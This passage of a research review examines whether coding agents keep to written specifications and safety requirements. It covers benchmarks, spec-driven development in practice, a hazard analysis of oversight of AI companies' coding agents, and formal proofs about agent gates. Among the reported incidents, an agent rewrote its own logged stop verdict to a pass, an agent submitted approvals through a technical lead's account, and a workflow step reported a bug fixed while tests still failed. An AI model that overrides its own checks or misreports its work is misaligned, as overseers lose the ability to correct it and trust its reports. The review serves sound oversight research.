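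With Satisfix, the share of DeepSWE tasks that GPT-5.6-Luna passed rose from 44.25 to 50.22 percent, averaged over four runs. For DeepSeek V4 Flash, it rose from 53.32 to 57.08 percent. When the researchers instead had GPT-5.6-Luna review its plan for mistakes at the same point, it passed 44.2 percent of tasks in a single run, one task more than the unmodified agent's 43.4 percent. Asking directly about departures from the requirements, without the story about the maintainers, made no difference.

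Wang and Zhang argue that the agent has already accepted its choice and so finds no mistake to report, while an adviser to the maintainers has a reason to mention it. The results fit this explanation fairly well for GPT-5.6-Luna, since most of the gain came from the 61 tasks in which it had reported satisficing. They fit less well for DeepSeek V4 Flash, which did worse with Satisfix on the 36 tasks where it reconsidered three or more satisficing choices.

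The requirements in these tasks are mostly about ordinary software features, not safety. An agent might follow "never pay without approval" more strictly than a rule about merging fields, but the experiment can't show whether it would.

### Guards that cover too little

Experiments on security are more relevant to the safety properties that scaffolds document, but many test the agent's code for security requirements that the task did not state. If the agent leaves out one of these protections, its code may be dangerous without contradicting its specification.

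*DualGauge* (Patir, Guo and colleagues, 2025) rewrote 307 tasks from older benchmarks as plain-language specifications and paired each with functional and security tests. It also examined 60 failed cases, half from models that wrote code directly and half from coding agents. Ten of the security failures concerned input control, the checks on what a program accepts from outside. In nine of these, the program had a guard, such as a length limit or a list of forbidden patterns, that looked reasonable but didn't cover the attack in the test.

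Ten cases are too few to give a reliable percentage. Still, the pattern resembles the shop's approval gate, which works for one refund tool but not the other.

Overall scores on DualGauge were low. GPT-5, the best of ten models in the main comparison, passed every test of both kinds on 14.8 percent of the Python tasks, and the coding agent Codex with GPT-5.4 did so on 24.3 percent. Much stronger models are now available, and the scores also exaggerate the danger. In 14 of the 15 functional failures the researchers sampled, the program returned its result in a form the tests didn't expect, often because the specification didn't define the form.

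In *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities*, Bai, Waseem and colleagues (2026) looked for "silent failures", where an agent's code passes the available functional checks but still has a security weakness. They gave 150 security tasks to seven agent frameworks and obtained 1,030 usable runs. Automatic scans flagged 252 results that had passed the functional checks. The researchers reviewed these by hand and confirmed 170 silent failures, or 16.5 percent of the usable runs.

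That percentage isn't a general failure rate for coding agents, because two of the three batches of tasks targeted failure patterns that the researchers wanted to see more of, and all seven frameworks ran GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. Nobody reviewed the results that passed the scans. The 1,030 runs also include some that failed the functional checks, so the percentage would be higher among results that looked successful.

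In 82 of the 170 cases, the agent left out a protection that the task called for. In 52 it introduced a new weakness, and in 36 (21 percent) it added an incomplete defence. By comparison, nine in ten of the input-control failures in DualGauge involved incomplete defences. The difference is partly due to the tasks, because Bai and colleagues' agents often started from insecure code, and in 42 cases they kept a dangerous function that was already there. Among the 61 input-handling failures, the closest match to the DualGauge cases, 33 had an incomplete defence.

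Four of the seven frameworks divide the work among several agents. Most of their failures involved a reviewer agent, which rarely flagged the weakness. In one case, the planning agent left out the requirement that file access stay within a safe folder. The next agent wrote code that followed the plan, and the reviewer approved the code after checking whether the feature was complete.

On 26 tasks, at least three frameworks failed in the same way, and these tasks account for 107 of the 170 cases. Every framework used the same model and similar prompts, so the cases are far from independent, and cross-checking with a second framework might have caught fewer of them than it would have if the frameworks had failed independently.

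Newer models also miss many security problems that they have to find themselves. *SecProbe* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, September 2026) tested nine frontier models on projects with hidden vulnerabilities, and the best combination of model and scaffold repaired 28.33 percent. But finding an unknown fault is harder than following a written rule, so this result is weak evidence about whether agents implement stated requirements.

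### Stating the security requirements

An agent may leave out a protection because it can't write one or because it doesn't know that the code needs one. In *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution*, Farinha (2026) tried to separate these causes. For each task, a program selected security requirements from a manual and gave them to the agent before it wrote the code. The requirements contained no code and no information about the tests.

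Farinha ran Claude Code on 59 DualGauge tasks with and without this help. With it, the share of programs that passed every security test rose from 44.1 to 78.0 percent. Results improved on 23 tasks and got worse on three. So in many cases the model could already write the protection and only needed to be told that it applied.

The programs also became stricter in ways that the functional tests didn't allow for, and the number that passed every functional test fell from 25 to 20. The number that passed everything, which Farinha had chosen in advance as the main measure, rose from 12 to 18, a difference small enough to be chance (p = 0.109).

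A second benchmark, BaxBench, runs real attacks against small web applications. The share of working applications that no attack broke rose from 65 percent (17 of 26) without the requirements to 86 percent (18 of 21) with them, mainly because fewer applications worked.

Some of the applications arguably stopped working for good reasons. One would not start with the short secret key that the benchmark supplied, and another required passwords of at least eight characters when the test used a password of five. Others had plain mistakes, such as a validator that rejected every valid input. A company that gave its agents stricter requirements could expect both kinds of failure, and it would have to decide which of its old tests were wrong.

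The figures depend heavily on how the researchers measured them. Without any added requirements, Claude Code with the same model passed all security tests on 44.1 percent of tasks in Farinha's experiment but on 19.4 percent of Python tasks in Patir and colleagues' experiment. Farinha used fewer tasks, a different judge model and stricter instructions about answer format. In two of Farinha's tasks, the judge marked every security test as passed based on reading code that had not run. Farinha wrote the manual, and one person classified the causes of failure.

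Both benchmarks test for known weaknesses but don't check whether a program meets the requirements it received. Farinha proposes measuring conformance, the share of applicable requirements that the code satisfies, and linking each requirement to the code that implements it. Data from one BaxBench run allow a first step, because 27 of 28 programs cited requirement numbers in their code. For the 15 requirements that each called for a single control, a text search found that control in the same file for 192 of 202 citations. A text search doesn't show whether the control works or whether the program uses it, so the shop's card-number filter would have passed even though the code never attached it to the logger.

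### When the author of the code also writes the tests

A coding agent given no tests has to write its own. Patir and colleagues found that agents submitted their work once these tests passed. An incomplete guard therefore stayed in the program whenever the agent's tests missed the same cases that the guard missed.

Suppose an agent interprets "refund" in the shop's approval rule as the refund of a whole order. It puts the approval check on `refund_order` but not on `refund_items`. If it then writes tests based on the same interpretation, they will cover only whole orders, and all of them will pass.

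An invented calculation shows how much this overlap can matter. A specification has 1,000 requirements, and the agent misreads 10 percent of them, so the code gets 100 wrong. Assume that a test reveals every misreading unless the person or model writing the test makes the same one. A test writer who repeats the agent's misreading 10 percent of the time leaves 10 faults undetected, or 1 percent of all requirements. One who repeats it 80 percent of the time leaves 80, or 8 percent:

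0.10 × 0.10 = 0.01, and 0.10 × 0.80 = 0.08

Both test writers could be equally careful and misread 100 requirements each. The second does worse only because the coding agent misread most of the same requirements. Using another model or a person to write the tests doesn't guarantee the lower figure, since an ambiguous sentence may mislead everyone who reads it.

Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, measured how much worse a model's tests are when it has seen faulty code. They collected incorrect solutions to short Python exercises, leaving out those with obvious faults. In one condition, they asked the model for tests in a conversation that already contained the task and the faulty solution, presented as the model's own answer. In the other, they asked for tests in a new conversation that contained only the task description. Across five models,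 tests written after the faulty code detected about 14 percent of the faults, compared with about 25 percent for tests written from the description alone.

Asking the model to reason step by step, summarise the code first or check its own tests didn't close the gap. The number of tests and the amount of code they ran didn't explain it either. Tests written from the description often triggered the faulty behavior less frequently than the other tests but detected it more often, probably because of the answers they expected. *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate* (2026) reports the same mechanism, in which a model assumes the faulty behavior is intended and writes a test that requires it.

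These detection rates are much lower than those in the invented calculation. If the 100 misread requirements were as hard to detect as Konstantinou and colleagues' faults, tests written after the code would miss 86 of them, and tests written from the description would still miss 75. The exercises were small and most of the models were inexpensive, so the rates may differ in a large project with a stronger agent.

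*SpecGuardBench* (Zhong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found a similar dependence on the code in real projects. The researchers gave four coding agents one written requirement, the project's code and an implementation that might or might not satisfy the requirement. They told the agents to treat the requirement as the standard and to write checks that would reject any violation and accept any valid implementation. The researchers then ran the checks on a correct version, a version with a violation that the project's own tests had missed, and valid versions that differed in ways the requirement allowed.

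No agent wrote checks that judged all the versions correctly on more than 63 percent of the 291 tasks. Many checks caught the violation but also rejected valid code, because they tested for implementation details that weren't in the requirement. The agents' scores fell by 19 to 31 points when the implementation they saw contained the violation, so a violating example could mislead them even when they had the correct requirement.

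Security instructions may be especially hard to turn into checks. When Voria and colleagues had a model write checking scripts for instructions, the scripts were acceptable for 62.9 percent of all instructions but only 48.5 percent of security instructions.

### Writing tests from the specification

*Specification Grounding Drives Test Effectiveness for LLM Code* (Haeri and Ghelichi, 2026) examines how having the specification helps a test writer. Two models wrote small functions from short descriptions that left out some of the rules, and 30 of their 48 drafts had bugs. One of the models, Claude Sonnet, then wrote tests without seeing the drafts, while the researchers varied the information it had and the way it worked.

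| What the test writer had | Bugs caught, of 30 |
|---|---|
| The short description | 0 |
| The short description, with twice as many tests | 3 |
| The short description, with instructions to plan the tests first | 2 |
| The short description, with instructions to test invalid inputs and edge cases | 18 |
| The specification as a paragraph | 27 |
| The specification as a list, with one test per rule | 30 |

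The specification's content mattered much more than its format. On three trickier tasks, tests written from the list also rejected no correct code. Tests from the writer who knew to try edge cases rejected correct code in 33 percent of checks, because that writer had to guess what the function should do.

These results don't directly measure independence between the tests and the code, because the model that wrote the function never saw the full specification and lacked information that the test writer had. In spec-driven development, the coding agent reads the same specification as the tester, and a rule it misunderstood may be harder to catch than one it never saw. The experiment does show that using the same model for both jobs doesn't necessarily ruin the tests. Claude Sonnet wrote all the tests and half of the drafts, and it still caught every bug when it had the list.

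The tasks were short functions with clear rules, which also partly explains why 30 of 30 bugs were caught. On four further tasks, tests written from the list caught 9 of 12 bugs. One of the missed bugs involved a rule that required a size of at least 1. The function wrongly accepted −1, but the tester tried only 0 as an invalid size, which the function already rejected. In separate experiments, *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026) found that generated tests detected at most about 30 percent of faults, even with explicit specifications and inputs that triggered the faults.

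A specification helps only with the rules it includes. When Haeri and Ghelichi removed the rules about invalid input, the number of bugs caught fell from 30 to 6. The remaining tests were all correct, so a developer who saw them pass would have had no sign that anything was missing. When they instead added a wrong rule beside the correct ones, the tests still caught all 30 bugs, but 15 of the 87 tests expected the wrong answer.

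The shop's owner could therefore have a second model write tests from the specification, without access to the code, and have it try every tool that can pay out money. These tests would probably expose the missing gate on `refund_items`. They would not reveal that three $150 refunds can go out unapproved, because the specification permits them. Formal proofs have the same limit. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) describes an agent that proved its code correct against a mistaken specification. The limit matters most when the agent also wrote the specification.

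## Field studies of projects where agents write specifications and code

In most of the experiments, people or benchmarks supplied the requirements and the agent wrote the code. In many working projects, the agent also writes the specification, which a person approves. This is common in spec-driven development, where a written specification guides the coding agent's implementation.

### What the tools prescribe

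With tools such as GitHub's Spec Kit and Amazon's Kiro, the developer and the agent produce several text files before any code: a specification of what the software must do, a plan or design for how to build it, and a task list that divides the work into steps for the agent. The developer doesn't have to write any of these. In Spec Kit, the agent drafts the specification from a general description and the developer reviews it.

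Agarwal, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Spec-Driven Development as Prescribed and as Practiced*, compared the documentation of five tools.

| Tool | When a person must approve | How the tool checks the code | What happens to the specification later |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenSpec | Never | On request, for each change | Kept current, beside a record of past changes |
| Spec Kit | The user starts each step | On request, for each change | The team decides |
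| Kiro | Between phases | Optional tests based on the requirements | Kept current |
| Conductor | Specification, plan and each phase | Tests written first, and a manual check in each phase | Archived or deleted after review |
| MoAI-ADK | Specification, before coding | Tests written first, and quality checks | Status updated after coding |

All of these checks apply to the change in progress. Agarwal and colleagues could not determine whether any of the tools later checks that an old specification still matches the code.

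### Who reads the specification

In a study from August 2026, Agarwal and colleagues interviewed 21 practitioners, eight of whom had built and released a tool for spec-driven development. They also analysed 99 relevant Reddit posts and comments, collected 470,795 specification files from 73,030 public GitHub repositories, and examined 266 active and popular repositories more closely.

Nearly everyone interviewed had agents draft their specifications. Seven people reviewed these drafts in full, seven skimmed them or read parts, and five left the review mainly to other agents. Nearly everyone then relied on agent-written tests to verify the code.

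Ten of the 21 participants approved the specification and let agents implement it with little supervision. They are the most exposed to an enforcement gap, but according to the study's participant lists, only three of them reviewed their specifications in full.

The repositories show few signs that a second person reads the specifications. In 98.3 percent of the specification files, all recorded changes came from one author, and bots wrote 68.5 percent of the comments attached to particular lines. However, teams may discuss specifications elsewhere, and OpenSpec produced 78.4 percent of the files in this sample, so the figures may not hold for other tools. The interview participants volunteered, so they are probably keener on the method than most developers, and their answers show which habits exist but not how common they are.

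Most participants said specifications made agents more reliable, although they couldn't separate this effect from improvements in the models. *The EPIC Framework for Spec-Driven Development* (2026) found that repositories with better specifications tended to have fewer bugs per thousand lines of code. The correlation was weak (−0.18), and it may arise because careful teams write both better specifications and less buggy code.

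### How specifications and code come apart

Agarwal and colleagues distinguish two ways in which a specification and its code diverge. Suppose a specification limits login sessions to 30 minutes. If the agent sets the limit to 60 minutes when it first writes the code, that is implementation drift. If the agent sets it to 30 and someone later changes it to 60 on purpose without updating the specification, that is specification decay. In both cases, a reader of the specification is wrong about a security limit, but the fix for drift is to change the code, and the fix for decay is to update the specification. An automatic comparison can detect the mismatch, but a person has to decide which of the two is wrong.

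Eight of the people interviewed described implementation drift, the field counterpart of the dropped requirements in Wang and Zhang's experiments. *Trust the Spec, Not the Code* (2026), a case study in online banking, reports a simple form of this drift in which the AI sometimes omitted tasks or whole sections without notice once specifications grew past a few pages. Nobody in that project read the code line by line.

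Seven people described specifications decaying, and the way teams work makes this likely. Developers often skip the specification for small changes and urgent repairs, and one said that a production hotfix leaves "no time for spec-driven development". But even a small change can alter behavior that several older specifications describe. Specifications that include implementation details can also become outdated when the software's behavior stays the same. In a sample classified by a language model, 77.6 percent of specifications included instructions on how to build the software, and most of those named particular classes, functions, files or library versions.

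Agents also tend to change code before documentation. Gao (2026), in *From Agent Behaviour to Agent-Friendly Documentation*, studied agents' pull requests (proposed sets of changes to a project). In those with several commits that changed both code and documentation, agents changed the code first 4.7 times as often as they changed the documentation first.

None of this evidence shows the rate at which specifications become outdated. In Agarwal and colleagues' sample, 81.5 percent of specification files have only one recorded commit. This is weak evidence of neglect, because many of these files are records of finished changes that nobody is supposed to update, and OpenSpec moves each record to an archive folder, which hides its earlier history. Among the OpenSpec files that teams are meant to keep current, 47.4 percent have a single commit, and even those may still be accurate if the behavior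 they describe hasn't changed.

Ghimire and Damian (2026), in *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?*, measured accuracy directly, though for instruction files. They checked two kinds of statement against the code and version history of 3,346 open-source projects. They estimate that only 2.2 percent of statements about file and folder locations were wrong, and developers fixed 61 percent of those that became outdated, mostly in the same commit that moved the code.

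Rules about which parts of a program may use others did much worse. The code already broke 33 of 184 such rules (18 percent) on the day someone wrote them, and nearly all of the 33 stayed broken. Decay can't explain the initial violations, because the rules were new. Ghimire and Damian conclude that the rules often describe the architecture a team wants instead of the one it has. The rules concern structure, not safety, but like safety properties, they are prohibitions that one overlooked piece of code can violate. A wrong folder name, by contrast, causes trouble as soon as someone looks for the folder.

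### When anyone compares them

Participants in Agarwal and colleagues' study said they compared specification and code mainly when they completed a change. Those who wanted to catch mismatches that arose later built their own checks, such as scheduled reviews by an agent or tests of the whole system that run on every change. These checks were expensive and not always reliable. One tool maker said a command for verifying code against its specification worked about half the time.

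An agent that changes one feature may pass all of that feature's tests but break a limit that an older specification sets for another feature. *The Spec Growth Engine* (2026), which proposes a tool to address this problem, calls it "silent drift".

*Specification-first convergence with an AI coding agent* (2026) describes a more thorough comparison, made during a large change to a program of about 717,000 lines. No human reviewed the new code. The specification was checked against the existing code repeatedly until the checks found nothing more. The agent then wrote the new code, and further audits compared it with the frozen specification. Abdo and Brom (2026) report in *A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow* that the project went through 31 audit passes and fixed 201 defects before a person ran the program. This was a single, unusually large change, and few teams would repeat 31 passes for every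 small edit afterwards.

### Student projects

Public repositories rarely preserve the request that led to a specification. *Is This Code Mine?* (Pinto, Freitas and Ribeiro, 2026) studies a university course that required students to record these requests, which gave the researchers access to many of them. In the autumn of 2026, 18 pairs of students had one week to build an application of at least 100,000 lines with coding agents. Each pair had to write a dated specification for each part before its code and label each commit with the agent that produced it.

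Agents committed 191 of the 277 specifications, or 69 percent. Students declared only three as handwritten. The other 83 had no declared origin, but agents had written at least four of them, so the agent-written share is probably higher than 69 percent.

The students' requests for specifications were often short. Pinto and colleagues found 27 such prompts, with a median length of 120 words. The shortest was "you can write the spec". The specifications that agents committed had a median length of 677 words, so much of the wording, and probably some of the decisions, came from the agent. The 27 prompts come from only eight projects, and the recorded sessions cover about half of the agents' commits.

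Of the specifications that agents committed, 91 percent listed acceptance criteria, compared with 73 percent of those with no declared origin. A reader therefore could not have spotted the agents' specifications by looking for gaps.

Students edited only 12 percent of the specifications after implementation began, or about one in six of those claimed as implemented in at least one commit. Fourteen percent of the specifications arrived in the same commit as the code they described, so that code had no earlier specification to follow. One student recalled that the tests kept passing although "there were still requirements of the specification that had not been implemented".

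One team falsified its commit history. On the day of the deadline, a student asked the agent for specifications dated from the project's first day, and the team replaced the original history, which had 39 commits and no specifications, with one that had 75 commits, 22 of which added specifications. Pinto and colleagues discovered this from GitHub's separate activity log. A researcher who relied only on commit dates would have concluded that the team wrote its specifications first.

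These results don't transfer directly to professional teams. Requirements have little time to change in a week, so the 12 percent is almost no evidence of how well a company maintains a specification over several years. The students also had a grade at stake and a size target that most couldn't meet, and 39 percent had never written a specification for an agent before. Nobody depended on the finished applications the way patients or customers depend on a company's software.

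The division of labour is easier to generalise, because Agarwal and colleagues also found it among experienced developers. In both groups, agents drafted most specifications and many people read only part of what the agents produced. The student records also suggest that a specification may look complete even when a person has contributed very little to it. Neither study checked whether the code met the specifications, so neither shows how often enforcement gaps occur.

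### A stop rule that the agent enforces on itself

Abdo and Brom examined a documented safeguard in use in their own Claude Code workflow. It requires work to stop if a file changes that no completed task had listed. After each block of tasks, the main agent compares the files, decides whether the rule applies, and logs the result. Almost every control in the workflow is an instruction like this one, with no separate program to enforce it.

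Across nine features in seven projects, the agent recorded undeclared changes in 11 of 247 checks. The rule stopped the work in four of those cases. In another, the agent logged a stop and seconds later ran a script to change the verdict to a pass. The script edited the wrong line, so the stop remained in the log, but the agent continued working.

Most of the changes were harmless. Six of the 11 cases came from software that synchronised files with the cloud, and in three the agent had acted on the authors' requests or with their permission. Continuing after an undeclared change was often sensible, but the written rule that any such change stops the work misdescribed the workflow. The count of 11 is too low, since Abdo and Brom found further undeclared changes in checks that the agent had recorded as clean.

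Five of the nine features were books, a research dossier or a paper, not software. Abdo and Brom designed the workflow and were its only users. Claude Code wrote the logs and also analysed them.

A rule enforced by software can fail similarly if the agent can supply the required approval. Abdo and Brom cite Adam Manji's twelve-week study of a financial technology startup that required someone other than the author to approve each change. After the rule took effect, 71 of 263 changes to the main code had no approval except one that an agent had submitted through the technical lead's account.

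### A healthcare platform whose operator did not read the code

*A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (Ferris and Bonilla, 2026) is a study of a project in which agents also wrote and ran many of the checks. An operator with no formal training in software engineering used coding agents to build a platform for a healthcare practice. The platform handled scheduling and payroll, helped with note-taking, and ran backups and audits in the background. Ferris and Bonilla interviewed the operator twice in 2026 and compared her account with six months of project records, where they existed.

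The operator approved each proposed approach before an agent implemented it. The change then went through automated tests and a review by a second agent that had not seen the first one's conversation. The operator then tried the change on a private copy of the platform and decided whether to release it. File permissions and the system's design prevented the agents from accessing the real patient data.

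This worked well for anything she could see on a screen, but failed most clearly for properties she could judge only from what the software reported.

| Property | What the reports suggested | What the software did |
|---|---|---|
| Backups | A usable backup existed | Several monitors checked only that intermediate steps had happened |
| Audits | The audit was running and finding nothing wrong | The audit had stopped, and nothing reported a failure |
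| Complete monitoring | The pass rate covered every check | The report left out checks that had returned no result |
| Automatic recovery | The monitor had found a failed job and was repairing it | The job was healthy but slow, and the repeated repairs disrupted operations |

The backup monitors may have worked as written. A backup job can start, finish and produce a file that nobody can restore, and a monitor that checks for those events will still report success. The only direct test of a backup is to restore the data and inspect it.

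Checks that never run can raise a reported pass rate. Suppose a platform has 20 checks, of which 16 pass, one fails and three never run. The pass rate is 94 percent (16 of 17) if the report counts only returned results, but 80 percent (16 of 20) if it counts every check that should have run. If the failing check also stopped running, the first figure would rise to 100 percent.

Ferris and Bonilla do not say how the operator discovered each fault. The disruption presumably exposed the faulty repairs. The other three faults produced no visible symptom, so they could have lasted until someone needed a backup or asked when the audit had last run. The operator also commissioned broader audits, by agents that had not taken part in the development, to look for problems that the normal process had missed, but they do not link any of the four discoveries to these audits.

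The automatic repair did the most damage because it could intervene based on the result of its own check, and that check was wrong. This is a different danger from an agent disabling a check while it repairs something else. If the automatic repair had only sent the operator a message, she would have lost a few minutes to the same mistake.

The operator learned not to accept a passing test as proof. She had agents recreate particular faults to confirm that the tests would catch them. This can expose a test that checks for the wrong thing, but it can't show that the test will still be running next month. An audit needs a separate way to show that it is still running, such as an alert when no report arrives by a fixed time.

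Ferris and Bonilla also compared the project's checks with 84 items from public security guidance and US health-privacy rules, and found that they covered 69. That is a good result for someone without training, but it only counts checks that exist, and the project's backups show that a safeguard can have checks and still not work.

The study covers one project, and the operator who described it had also built it, which may have made the account too favourable. The study doesn't count the checks that worked, so it can't show how often such failures happen. The reviewing agents came from the same family of models as the agent that wrote the code, so they may have missed the same kinds of errors.

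### A hazard analysis of AI companies' coding agents

AI companies use coding agents on their own software, including systems that may train and test later models. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) analyses how oversight of these agents could weaken, using a model of a generic company built from public documents. The paper states that the researchers haven't confirmed that any of the hazards it describes occur in practice.

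One of their methods, the Functional Resonance Analysis Method, looks for harm that arises when every part of a system works normally. Applied to coding agents, it produced a hazard called "codebase saturation", which develops in a loop:

1. An agent writes code, together with an explanation of what the code does.
2. A developer submits the work, and a reviewer accepts it.
3. The work becomes part of the project.
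4. The agent reads the project as background for its next task.

After many rounds, the project's tests and documentation increasingly reflect the agent's own judgements. Reviewers rely on those tests and documents to spot abnormal code, so an error the agent makes consistently can enter them and look normal to reviewers.

Suppose the shop's agent misreads "refund" as the refund of a whole order and also updates the manual to say that approval applies to "whole-order refunds above $200". The manual no longer contains the owner's original promise, so anyone who later compares it with the code will find no enforcement gap, even though large partial refunds still go out without approval.

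Experiments support parts of this loop. Konstantinou and colleagues found that models wrote weaker tests after seeing faulty code. Abdo and Brom also cite an experiment by Xu and Wu in which agents followed an outdated instruction file over the existing code in 90.1 percent of their choices when given no corrective instruction. Neither result shows that errors build up over months in a real company.

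Carlucci and colleagues describe a related hazard in the second step. The reviewer receives the agent's explanation along with the code, and may confirm what the agent meant to do instead of judging what the code does. They argue that this can happen even to a careful reviewer with plenty of time.

Automatic monitoring may come too late to correct a reviewer's mistake. According to Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab's own code*, OpenAI reports that a model reviews about 99.9 percent of its internal coding traffic, roughly 30 minutes after the work is done. At Anthropic, people read about thirty summaries a week. A change could therefore enter the project before a warning arrives and become part of what the agent reads next.

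The method assumes that people and systems are doing their best, so it doesn't cover an agent that deliberately evades its monitors. A language model helped suggest the candidate hazards, and the researchers discarded two that seemed unrealistic or amounted to ordinary software quality problems. Testing the rest would require records from inside the companies, such as how many changes each reviewer handles and how the quality of reviews changes over time.

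## Formal proofs about scaffolds and what they assume

Reviews, tests and monitors cover only part of what a scaffold can do. A formal proof can cover every possible run, but it applies to a mathematical description of the scaffold, so its guarantee holds for the software only to the extent that the software matches that description. Several research groups published such proofs for agent scaffolds in 2026.

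### An approval gate with five states

The shop's approval rule is a small example. For a single refund above $200, a model of the gate needs two variables: the status of the request ("none", "waiting", "accepted" or "rejected") and whether the shop has paid. Four actions change them.

| Action | Possible when | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Request | Status is "none" | Status becomes "waiting" |
| Accept | Status is "waiting" | Status becomes "accepted" |
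| Reject | Status is "waiting" | Status becomes "rejected" |
| Pay | Status is "accepted" and the shop has not paid | The shop has paid |

The rule then becomes an invariant, a condition that must hold in every state the gate can reach:

paid ⇒ status = accepted

A model checker starts from the initial state, tries every possible action, and repeats this from each new state until it finds no new states. Here it finds five of the eight conceivable combinations. The shop has paid in only one of them, and in that one the status is "accepted", so the invariant holds.

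Now add the shop's second tool, `refund_items`, as an action that pays whatever the status is. All eight combinations become reachable, and three of them violate the invariant. The checker reports a shortest route to a violation, known as a counterexample:

(none, not paid) → `refund_items` → (none, paid)

A counterexample helps a developer because it shows exactly how the rule fails. The drawback of model checking is that the number of states grows quickly. Ten independent refunds have 5¹⁰ states, nearly 10 million, so people usually check a small version of a system and hope that a larger one behaves the same way.

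A deductive proof shows, without listing the states, that the invariant holds at the start and that no action can break it. The invariant holds at the start because the shop has not paid. "Request" and "Reject" happen only when the status is not "accepted", so by the invariant the shop has not paid, and neither action pays. "Accept" makes the status "accepted", and "Pay" requires the status to be "accepted" already. The same argument works for any number of refunds. If `refund_items` is added, the proof fails at that action.

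Sometimes the invariant has to be stronger than the property being proved. Suppose the shop wanted to prove only that it never pays a rejected refund. This property allows a refund to be paid while it is still waiting, but rejecting that refund would then violate the property. A refund can never be both waiting and paid, but the proof needs the stronger invariant to rule that state out.

Programmers using the language Dafny, or the tool Verus for Rust, write such conditions into the code, and an automatic solver works through the cases. A proof assistant such as Lean uses a small trusted core to check every step of a proof written by a person or a language model. Nobody therefore has to trust a model that writes a proof, as long as a person has checked the statement being proved.

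### Proofs that hold for any model

A proof about a scaffold also has to represent the language model, whose behavior nobody can specify. Moon and Varshney (2026), in *Containment Verification*, solve this by assuming almost nothing about it. In their Dafny code, the model is a procedure with no body, so the verifier must allow for every action it could return. They applied the method to PocketFlow, a very small agent framework, using an interface with four kinds of action, and proved three properties:

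- The agent reads files only inside its workspace folder.
- It calls only tools on an approved list.
- Its loop stays within a step limit.

The proof connects two state machines. The abstract one defines which events the policy permits, and the detailed one describes how the framework handles each action. Dafny checks that every step of the detailed machine matches a permitted step of the abstract one, and treats a refused action as a step with no effect. Dafny then translates the verified code into Python.

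Since the proof covers every action, it holds even if the model is confused or hostile. Its practical value depends on how narrow the actions are. If the approved list includes a general-purpose shell, the second property guarantees only that the agent used the shell, not what it did there. Most coding agents have such a tool, which Moon and Varshney acknowledge "collapses the guarantee onto the primitive". The step limit also guarantees less than it seems to, since a similar proof would succeed for the shop's code even though each sub-agent there restarts the count.

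As far as Moon and Varshney know, this was the first deductive verification of an agent framework. They chose PocketFlow because it is minimal, and they name larger frameworks such as LangChain as the next step.

*Lean4Agent* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) makes the opposite assumption about the model. Its Lean library gives each step of a workflow a precondition and a postcondition, then checks that earlier steps establish whatever later steps need. The proofs assume that if a step's precondition holds, the model can achieve its postcondition. If a workflow includes the step "confirm that a manager accepted the refund", the library can prove that the payment step depends on it, but the proof assumes that the model confirms this properly.

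After a run, another layer of the library checks whether the steps met their postconditions. Lean evaluates conditions that have a formal definition, and ordinary programs check others, such as whether a web address works. A language model assesses conditions stated only in plain words. In one run, this layer traced a failure to a step that had reported a bug as fixed while tests were still failing.

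The method seems to help people design better workflows. On 50 hard programming problems, workflows that passed the formal check solved an average of 58.3 percent, compared with 43.5 percent for those that failed it, though the comparison used only three workflows of each kind. For a safety property, however, having a model judge a condition after the run is a form of monitoring, and the proof adds no guarantee that the condition held.

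### Whether the proof is about the code that runs

*Stop Means Stop* shows how much work it takes to connect a proof with a running program. Khan's external gate, SoundGate, is a small Rust program that each action must pass through before it runs. It refuses an action if someone has cancelled the run or rejected the action, or if the action has already gone ahead. It holds actions that need approval and releases the rest. Khan checked this logic with four tools.

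| Tool | What it examined | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Verus | A model of the gate that handles one request at a time | All safety properties proved |
| TLC, a model checker for the specification language TLA+ | Requests in every possible order, for up to four runs with three actions each | No violation in 74,805,201 states |
| TLAPS, a proof system for TLA+ | Any number of runs and actions | All 68 proof obligations met |
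| Loom | The Rust code itself, with two threads competing | No violation in three small tests |

The largest TLC search covered four runs and took about 29 minutes on 16 threads. It had exactly 93⁴ states, and the search with three runs had 93³, so a fifth run would probably raise the total to about 7 billion. The unlimited version therefore needed a deductive proof.

Only Loom examined the deployed code. The other three tools worked on models of it, and their results don't show that the models are accurate. To test the Verus model's accuracy, Khan turned it into a program, then gave that program and the real gate the same random sequences of requests. Their decisions and internal states matched after each of 12 million operations.

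Khan does not call this test a proof, because it samples the possible sequences instead of covering them all. When n trials show no difference, the true rate of differences is below about 3/n with 95 percent confidence, or one in 4 million operations here. SoundGate can process about 12,000 requests a second, so at full load the bound alone would still allow a difference every five or six minutes. The bound also assumes that real requests resemble the random ones. A second, much smaller test covered all 14,580 possible transitions for two runs with two actions each, and the model and code matched on every one.

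The checks could detect some mistakes. When Khan planted five faults in the code, the exhaustive test caught four and Loom caught the fifth, which appears only when a decision and a cancellation coincide. During development, random testing exposed a real fault that let the gate release the same action twice. Model checking then found that a late rejection could leave an action recorded as both released and rejected. Another passage in the paper names two different defects, so it is unclear exactly which defects were found during development.

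A more direct solution is to run the code that the proof is about. In *Agenra*, Shivakumar, Priya and Gao (2026) wrote the core of their permission monitor in Lean and proved theorems about the functions that the compiled program calls. *Tether* likewise uses its Lean definition of a policy to make decisions during a run. Both systems still need unproved software around the Lean code.

| | Agenra | Tether |
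|---|---|---|
| Actions controlled | Calls to tools with declared effects | Shell commands and the programs they start |
| What is proved | Calls stay within permissions and usage limits, and certain permission changes keep existing workflows possible | Seven properties of one policy, such as keeping secret data on local machines, for any number of actions |
| What runs | The compiled Lean core, called from Python | The Lean policy, which receives actions inferred from system calls |
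| Trusted without proof | The Python code that translates policies and calls tools, and the tools' declarations | The inference step, the tracing software, the network proxy and the operating system |

Agenra's main theorems concern changes to permissions. Suppose an agent has one permission to delete file B once and a second to delete file A once, and the monitor always uses the first permission that fits. Someone then widens the first permission to cover either file. An agent that deletes A now uses up the widened permission, so it can delete A again, which is unwanted, but can no longer delete B, which breaks a legitimate workflow.

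On a test set that the researchers wrote themselves, Agenra's checks certified all 21 changes that kept existing workflows possible and none of the 30 that didn't. The checks don't test whether a change is safe. For example, a change that raises the limit on sending a report from one to two passes the checks, and the agent can then send the report twice.

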